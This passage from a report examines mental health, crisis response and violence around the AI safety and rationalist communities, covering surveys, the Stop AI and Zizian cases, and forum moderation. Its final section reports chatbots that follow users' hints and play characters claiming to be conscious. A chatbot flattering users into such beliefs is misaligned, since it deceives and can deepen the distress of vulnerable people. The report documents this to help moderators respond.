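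Taylor describes five people, including herself, who became psychotic or severely paranoid. Whether five is a lot depends on how many people belonged to the "social circle". Suppose 1 in 1,000 people of similar age and background becomes psychotic each year (an invented rate). A circle of 300 people would then have about one case over three years on average, and the probability of five or more would be about 0.2%. A circle of 3,000 would have nine on average, so five would be unremarkable. There is no agreed definition of who belonged to the circle, and it is easy to define it around the known cases.

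Even a clearly higher rate of mental illness in the community would not show that the community caused it, because people who are already struggling may be drawn to a group that promises to make them wiser and more effective. Brennan's interviews cannot show the cause either. Brennan belongs to the community and interviewed former partners and clients, who may have spoken more frankly as a result but were not a random sample. Brennan concludes that strange beliefs did more damage than isolation or manipulation, but many academics who study abusive groups think the reverse. Most of the groups concerned exposed people to both, which makes the effects hard to separate.

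A fellowship that receives far more good applications than it can accept could provide better evidence by surveying the people it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, before the programme and a year later. Rejection is upsetting in itself, which could distort the comparison, but the two groups would at least have started with similar ambitions and beliefs.

### Surveys of people in the field

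The most relevant recent survey covers people working on problems such as AI safety, other threats to humanity's survival and animal welfare. Spencer Greenberg described the results in a June 2026 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

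| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, a fear of secretly not being good enough | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

The median respondent reported six problems. About half (52%) said such problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Chronic strain seems far more common in this group than the kind of breakdown Taylor described.

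Clearer Thinking, the organisation Greenberg runs, recruited people for a survey about "psychological challenges" through an open call on the EA Forum. People who had faced such challenges were probably more likely to answer. If they were twice as likely, a true figure of 29% who had considered cutting back or leaving would appear as 45%. The call also invited people working on climate change and global health, so the results do not give a rate for AI safety alone. Inviting people who had left the field should have reduced one source of bias, but someone who had left in distress might no longer read the forum.

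It is also unclear how much of the strain comes from thinking about catastrophe. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Those respondents also chose whether to take part, and the questions differed. Still, many AI safety researchers, like early-career academics, face short contracts, long hours and constant competition for the next position, which may cause strain regardless of any worry about AI.

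### People who report wrongdoing, and people they accuse

Research on whistleblowers' health comes from other industries and relies on small samples. The pharmaceutical study that Beri and Baker cite had no comparison group and covered only people whose fraud cases had ended in settlements. Van der Velden and colleagues (2019) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with the general population. About 85% of the whistleblowers had severe or very severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression, distrust or poor sleep. Symptoms reached a clinical level in 48%, a far higher share than in the comparison group.

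The sample is so small that these percentages could be far from the true rates, and recruiting through support groups and lawyers may over-represent whistleblowers in distress. A single survey after the event cannot separate the effects of retaliation from those of a long legal case or of problems that began earlier. The results are a good reason to offer support early, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI researcher is to become ill if she reports her employer.

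There seem to be no comparable figures for people accused of misconduct in AI safety or effective altruism. Individual cases suggest that the strain can be serious, though an accused person's distress does not show whether the accusation is true. Nonlinear's founders said they were terrified by accusations they considered false. An accused person in a small community may also lose friends and work before an investigation ends.

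An organisation can support both sides of a complaint without deciding who is right. It can give each person a separate support contact who plays no part in the investigation, and pay for outside counselling for both. It can also tell them when to expect the next update, even if the update is only that the investigator needs another two weeks. Any confidentiality rules should still let them discuss the case with a clinician, a lawyer and at least one trusted friend.

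### Preventive measures and the evidence for them

No controlled trial appears to have tested preventive measures in AI safety groups. The case for each rests on accounts like Taylor's, practice in other professions and research on ordinary workplaces.

Separating the roles of manager and therapist is the easiest measure to justify. Taylor points out that debugging, unlike most therapy, was not done between strangers. A group could forbid anyone who influences a person's pay, funding or housing from leading psychological sessions with that person, and make all such sessions voluntary. The only evidence that this would prevent illness is testimony, but the rule adds little burden and protects people from having what they confide used against them. Managers could still help someone plan a week's work.

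The evidence for outside clinicians is stronger, because many trials support psychological treatments for anxiety and depression in the general population. Clinicians may need to adapt their methods for people who work on catastrophic risks. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients often weigh the evidence for and against a worrying thought. Greenberg warns that this is unhelpful for someone who has studied the evidence for years and still thinks the danger is real. A clinician can help such a person to sleep, or to check the news less often, without taking a view on when superintelligence will arrive. Employers can pay through insurance or a fixed allowance, so that they never learn who sought treatment. The clinician should also be outside the patient's social circle, and finding one takes some effort in Berkeley.

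General wellness schemes are a poor substitute for changing the work itself. Fleming (2024) used data on 46,336 people in 233 organisations to compare British workers who had taken part in programmes such as resilience training and wellbeing apps with colleagues who had not. Participants were generally no better off. Workers were not randomly assigned to the programmes, and those who already felt worse may have been more likely to sign up. Even so, an employer whose staff work every weekend would do better to reduce their workload than to offer them a meditation app.

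Employers should set a minimum amount of leave, and senior staff should visibly take it, because optional leave may go unused in a group that admires overwork. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, admitted to working hard partly to be admired for it. Rodriguez also describes fear as an alarm meant for short bursts of drastic action, not a state in which people can work productively for years. Greenberg compares the problem to training for the Olympics, where even athletes who care only about winning have to rest. De Bloom and colleagues (2009) pooled earlier studies of holidays and found modest benefits that faded soon after people returned to work, which suggests that regular evenings and weekends off matter more than one long break.

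The evidence for having friends outside the field comes mostly from personal accounts. Taylor grew distant from old friends and family who did not understand why her work mattered so much, and Curzi reported something similar. In Greenberg's survey, fewer than a third of respondents reported loneliness, so a busy social life inside the community may hide the problem until someone falls out with the community. Employers shouldn't choose anyone's friends, but they can avoid making staff more dependent than necessary by keeping housing separate from the job, holding some social events away from the office and paying enough for staff to save several months' expenses. People with savings and a lease in their own name can more easily object to a bad decision or leave.

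Limits on secrecy would have addressed several of Taylor's complaints, although nobody can say whether they would have kept her well. A confidentiality policy can protect technical results while leaving staff free to discuss their hours, treatment and state of mind with anyone. Someone whose distress concerns a secret project needs to be able to talk to a person who is cleared to hear the details but is not their manager. The policy should also let staff ask why a rule exists and appeal to someone else if the answer makes no sense.

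Work with disturbing material, such as AI torture scenarios or users' requests for images of child abuse, needs its own precautions. In a related field, Bennett, Di Cara and Winstone's *Do no harm* calls for guidelines to protect mental health researchers, much as existing rules protect the people they study. The proposal draws on a 2025 survey, not a test of the guidelines. An AI company could start by describing the material to people before they accept the work, limiting how long they do it, and letting them move to another project without proving they are ill.

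### When concern for someone's health discredits a critic

Any organisation that looks out for its members' health can misuse that concern. A manager who dislikes a complaint may tell colleagues that he is worried about the person who made it. He may suggest a few weeks' leave, sincerely believing that this is kind, but the critic then loses access to meetings and documents while others make the disputed decision. If she protests, colleagues may take her anger as confirmation that she is unwell.

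Taylor recalls that as she and her friends began to question the community's institutions, more people called them crazy. After Alexander replied to her first post, its score fell from above 200 to 61, while his comment reached 382. She took this to mean that readers thought he had discredited her. Alexander had a legitimate reason to discuss her psychosis, because she had made it public and linked it to conditions around MIRI and CFAR. But his theory about Vassar had no bearing on whether MIRI had told its researchers not to ask about one another's work. Readers who dismissed her whole account because of her illness would have dismissed that claim too.

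Illness can distort what a person remembers or how they interpret it. Taylor feared that a MIRI executive might have her assassinated, which she herself describes as a paranoid fantasy. An investigator should therefore divide an account into separate claims and look for messages, documents or witnesses that bear on each, just as they should when the person giving the account is healthy.

An organisation can prevent most misuse of wellbeing concerns by having different people handle the complaint and the critic's wellbeing. Whoever answers the complaint should not mention the critic's health, and whoever offers help should do so privately and ask what the critic wants. Leave should normally be voluntary. If the critic takes it, the investigation should continue, and she should still be able to submit evidence and see the outcome. If the employer thinks she is unfit to work, an independent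 clinician should assess her, and nobody should tell the clinician that the critic is a troublemaker.

Colleagues can also make the opposite mistake and say nothing to someone who has stopped sleeping, for fear of seeming to discredit them. Taylor thought people around her should have discussed her strange ideas more openly, as Leverage did. Alexander thought MIRI had been right to worry, because psychosis calls for urgent treatment.

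## Responding when a member is in crisis or may be dangerous

A colleague who has stopped sleeping, or who talks only about the end of the world, usually needs help and is not a danger to others. In rare cases, the same signs precede violence. Organisers and moderators are seldom trained to tell the difference, and they may have only hours to decide what to do. A small group can borrow procedures from crisis services and from specialists who assess threats against schools and public figures.

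### What to do, in order

Organisers should first work out whether the person is in distress, poses a threat, or both. The person's words and actions matter more here than their beliefs. Fein and Vossekuil (1999) studied 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or approached them intending to, and found that fewer than one in ten had communicated a direct threat to the target or the police. The absence of a threat is therefore weak evidence that someone is safe. Meloy and colleagues (2012) list eight warning behaviours, including preparing an attack, telling a third party about it, a first act of violence, and talk of having no other option left. These behaviours, drawn from past cases, are grounds for acting quickly, but they can't predict who will attack.

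| What people have noticed | What to do that day |
|---|---|
| Sleeplessness, despair or frightening beliefs, with no talk of harming anyone | Talk privately and help the person arrange to see a clinician |
| Talk of suicide | Stay with the person and call a crisis line together |
| Talk of violence as justified, with no target | Ask directly what they mean, write down the answer and consult a threat-assessment professional |
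| A target, a search for weapons or an assault | Call the police and warn anyone at risk |

Next, someone the person likes should speak to them privately, unless that would be unsafe. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the American crisis service, advises people to ask directly about suicide, listen, keep the person away from any means of killing themselves, connect them with help, and check on them afterwards. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research and found no evidence that asking about suicide makes people more suicidal. If the person seems deluded, it is more useful to ask about sleep, drugs and fear, and whether they feel they have to stop somebody. Arguing about the delusion rarely helps.

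A member in crisis can usually name a relative or old friend they trust. Someone outside the community is often the best person to contact, because colleagues may share the belief that is frightening the member. If a life is in danger, organisers should call that relative or friend even without the member's permission.

In many American cities, a crisis line can send a mobile team of clinicians. Federal guidelines recommend that these teams work without police unless the circumstances require them. Privacy law limits what a clinician may tell a patient's colleagues, but it doesn't stop them from telling the clinician what they have seen. In California, housemates, employers and some co-workers can ask a court to temporarily remove a dangerous person's guns.

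Organisers should warn anyone the person might attack, even if they learned of the danger in confidence. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. Organisers usually have no such legal duty, but their promises of confidentiality should include an exception for these warnings. The warning should cover what the person said, when they said it and whether the police know, but not guesses about a diagnosis.

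Someone should keep dated notes of every call and decision, and moderators should save a threatening post before hiding it. This should happen before the group decides what to tell other members. In most cases of distress, the group should tell them nothing, because they have no need to know. If there is a danger that members could avoid or help prevent, they need to know what to look for and whom to call.

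### Stop AI's week in November 2025

Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024. He and others had met through PauseAI, a larger campaign group that forbids its volunteers to block doors or break the law, and they wanted more confrontational protests. Kirchner repeatedly and publicly pledged nonviolence. He often said that AI might kill his sister. Friends found him hot-headed and dogmatic, and one fellow activist sometimes urged him to take a breath.

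On Sunday 16 November 2025, Kirchner quarrelled with other organisers about the wording of a message and walked out of a meeting. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, says Kirchner came back that evening and demanded access to its money. Hall refused because he was afraid of what Kirchner might spend it on, and says Kirchner punched him several times in the head. Hall says that on Monday Kirchner was apologetic but said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the San Francisco police, but this had no result.

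The group expelled Kirchner and for a few days dealt with the matter privately. Then he missed a court hearing about an earlier blockade of OpenAI. Members found his flat unlocked and his phone and laptop inside, but he was gone, so they called the police again and alerted AI companies. On Friday 21 November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Techdirt, citing Wired, describes an internal alert that an activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to acquire weapons.

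Stop AI named Kirchner the next day. Its statement, quoted in the EA Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, accused him of assault and called his behaviour volatile and erratic. Everything known about the quarrel comes from his former colleagues, because he disappeared before giving his side. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

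If Hall's account is right, by Monday the organisers had seen a first act of violence and heard Kirchner renounce nonviolence. They had kept the money from him, and they called the police that day. The companies heard about this only after he had disappeared. An earlier warning might have given them several more days to prepare, but Kirchner had apparently named no target, and an alarmed security guard could have hurt him. The organisers could have asked a threat-assessment professional on Monday whether to warn the companies, and arranged for a friend to see him every day. One adviser to the group later wrote about feeling responsible for not foreseeing how far he might go.

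Naming Kirchner let potential targets know whom to look out for and may have helped the friends who were searching for him, but it also permanently linked him to a plan he may never have had.

Stop AI had to explain these decisions again in April 2026, when someone attacked Sam Altman and both protest groups faced questions. According to Fortune, the group replied that it had removed Kirchner and another co-founder, Reichstadter, in 2025 and had "always adhered to nonviolent activism". Dated records make such an answer much easier to believe. A protest group can't vet everyone who joins an open chat server, but it can show what its organisers saw there and what they did about it.

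Techdirt blames AI doom rhetoric for turning abstract fears into threats against the people building AI. Fear clearly troubled Kirchner. But many AI safety researchers, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, share that fear without threatening anyone, so the rhetoric alone cannot explain who turns to violence. Hall wanted Stop AI to offer people more hope. He thought this change of message had left Kirchner feeling betrayed and scared.

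### The Zizians before the killings

The Zizians are a small circle of computer scientists and others associated with a blogger called Ziz LaSota. Outsiders invented the name, and the people it describes deny having a leader or being a group. They hold radical views about veganism, gender and AI. Authorities have linked them to six deaths, including those of two members.

LaSota came to the Bay Area hoping to work on AI risk. CFAR's Anna Salamon tried to keep her out of one programme because of her strange beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns.

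In November 2019, LaSota and three others protested at a CFAR reunion in masks and robes. An emergency call led police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters had guns, and a SWAT team came. The group accused CFAR's staff of lying to the police, which deepened the rift. Callers in such a situation should make clear to the dispatcher what they have seen and what they are only guessing.

After the protest, the pseudonymous Mojave published a site, *The Zizians*, warning people not to join the group. Some of the warning was about conduct, such as pressing recruits to leave partners and friends, using exhaustion to make them suggestible, and wanting to punish people who eat meat. Mojave also noted that the group thought it was never right to surrender, however strong the opponent. But Mojave mixed these signs with jargon, dark clothing and the protesters' transgender identity, and called LaSota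 a "master manipulator", so readers could easily take the site for part of a feud. Its hostility also gave people already drawn to LaSota a reason to distrust the rest of the site.

The most direct signs of violence appeared outside the community. In a dispute over unpaid rent in Vallejo, California, a member of the group allegedly brandished a knife, and the landlord, Curtis Lind, began carrying a pistol. In August 2022, LaSota apparently faked her own death. By Lind's account, several people attacked him with knives and a sword that November. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. On New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed the parents of another associate, Michelle Zajko, in Pennsylvania.

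### A careful warning and its limits

In early 2023, an anonymous author published *A community alert about Ziz*. It described the known events, with links, and reported that LaSota had repeatedly called for the deaths of whole classes of people. The author said they knew of no concrete plan for more violence. They expected to have some facts wrong, promised corrections, and gave an email address and an anonymous form for people with information. They also asked readers to consider what they should do both if the author's best guesses were right and if they were wrong.

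One commenter later explained that the alert was of little use to most LessWrong readers, who never attend meetups, but that it helped to inform the few organisers who didn't already know to keep LaSota out. The alert could do much less for people outside the forum. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death shortly before he was due to testify about the 2022 attack. Three days later, a traffic stop in Vermont ended in a shootout that killed the border agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group.

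Bauckholt had attended a CFAR event in 2019 and cut off her friends in autumn 2023, months after the alert. An acquaintance writing in *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a LessWrong discussion, had seen her as a "nonviolent nerd" who was perhaps overzealous in protecting her community. Someone in the same thread asked how people would notice if they or a friend started down a similar path. Sudden silence towards old friends is one sign, though people also withdraw because of depression, a new relationship or a demanding job. A friend who notices the silence can keep writing and ask others whether they have heard anything.

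News coverage reached people the forums could not. In February 2025, a landowner in Maryland found LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank parked near his home and called the police. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), a trooper testified that a dispatcher had told him about an Associated Press article on the group, published the day before. The article heightened his suspicions, and police arrested all three.

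### Where the court cases stand

Nobody has yet stood trial for any of the six deaths. The charges are allegations, and LaSota is not charged with killing anyone.

| Event | Charges | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham: attempted murder, and murder for allegedly causing Borhanian's death | Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |
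| Deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko: first-degree murder and conspiracy | Prosecutors filed charges in June 2026; she had earlier denied killing them |
| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder: murder | Awaiting trial |
| Killing of Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut: murder | Not-guilty plea; prosecutors seek the death penalty; hearing on evidence in September 2026 |
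| Purchase of guns in Vermont | Zajko: false statements to a dealer | Pending in June 2026 |
| Arrests in Maryland, February 2025 | LaSota, Zajko and Blank: state gun, drug and trespassing charges | Pending in June 2026 |
| LaSota's guns in Maryland | LaSota: federal charge of having guns while a fugitive | Not-guilty plea; she will represent herself |

VTDigger's *Teresa Youngblut denies murder charge, other offenses in fatal shooting* (2025) reports the plea in Vermont. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) covers the Pennsylvania charges. In it, the prosecutor says "We don't have a smoking gun" and that he did not know who Zajko's alleged co-conspirators were. Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) has the latest news of LaSota. One of the four people from the 2019 protest pleaded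 no contest to misdemeanours in 2026. That person reports leaving the group before the attack on Lind, and no public report links them to the later deaths.

Blank left jail on bail in February 2026 (Associated Press, *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out*, 2026). His lawyer had argued that the court should not hold him "because of the company in which he was arrested". The same caution applies to anyone writing a warning, because a group label can make every associate sound like a murderer. Even Courthouse News (2025) stated as fact that Snyder had killed Lind, in the same sentence that said Snyder was awaiting trial.

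### Why strange beliefs and harsh criticism reveal so little

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and prosecutors have tied killings to one of them. Strange beliefs are far too common in the rationalist community to identify the few people who might hurt someone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of a community's 10,000 members will one day attack someone, and that 500 members hold beliefs their colleagues find alarming. Even if 4 of the 5 attackers are among those 500, a member with alarming beliefs has only a 0.8% chance of being an attacker. Suppose also that 3 of those 4, and just 2 of the other 496, have chosen a target or looked for a weapon. A member who has alarming beliefs and has done either of these things then has a 60% chance of being an attacker. Excluding all 500 for their beliefs would punish 496 people who would never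 attack anyone and still miss one attacker.

Harsh criticism is also a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. LaSota and her associates accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against transgender women and of paying to cover up sexual misconduct. Many other people have made serious accusations against leading organisations, and almost none of them have threatened anyone. An organisation that treats angry critics as a security problem avoids having to answer their accusations.

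### Keeping someone out without cutting them off

Exclusion protects the people at an event, but it can also cut someone off from the last friends who might talk them out of violence. The US Secret Service's 2018 guide to preventing school attacks warns that removing a student from school does not eliminate the risk, because former students have carried out attacks and an expelled student may lose contact with supportive adults. Adults in a loosely organised movement are even harder to keep track of than students.

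Letting a member who may be dangerous stay can also harm others. If CFAR had kept inviting LaSota, she would have had easier access to new recruits, including isolated people who were especially vulnerable to her. Stop AI could hardly have asked Hall to keep working with Kirchner, who Hall said had punched him. Neither case can show whether exclusion made violence more or less likely, because nobody knows what LaSota or Kirchner would have done if they had stayed.

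A group can reduce both risks by ending a member's access while staying in touch with them. It can bar the member from events, shared housing, money and internal chats, and ask one person outside the quarrel to write or call regularly. That person should volunteer for the role, know when to call the police, and never meet the member alone if there has been violence. The group should also tell the member whether they can return and what would have to change first. If the member refuses all contact, the group can give their relatives a number to call.

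### People who believe they have awakened a chatbot

Forum moderators have a harder task because they may know nothing about a distressed user beyond a single post. In 2025, LessWrong moderator Raymond Arnold wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Many of these posts were similar, and chatbots seemed to have written much of the text.

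LessWrong's moderators check new users' first posts before publishing them, so they could reject most of these submissions without exposing the authors to ridicule. A policy from March 2025 also restricted text written by language models. At Arnold's request, Justis Mills, who edits drafts for LessWrong users, wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), which moderators could send with a rejection. Mills explains that a chatbot tends to follow the user's lead, so someone who hints that it is conscious may soon be talking to a character that says it is. He adds that many other people have had nearly identical experiences, often with a chatbot that names itself "Nova".

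In *Your LLM-Assisted Scientific Breakthrough Probably Isn't Real* (2025), another LessWrong user, eggsyntax, suggests testing a supposed discovery by asking a different model to assess it critically in a fresh conversation. This can help someone who is merely mistaken, but it may do little for someone with a fixed delusion, who can dismiss the second model as less awake than the first.

These replies treat the user with respect and take moderators little time, which matters at 20 posts a day. But a rejection can also send a frightened person back to the chatbot, because no one else agrees with them. Moderators can't diagnose anyone from a post, and most of these authors may be well. If a post mentions days without sleep, a mission that only the author can carry out, or a wish to die, a moderator should send a separate personal message. The moderator can leave the theory aside, ask whether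 someone nearby knows how the author is doing, suggest a few days away from the chatbot, and give the number of a local crisis line. If the author describes an immediate danger to anyone, the moderator should contact emergency services where the author lives and give them the post and any information the forum has about the author's location.
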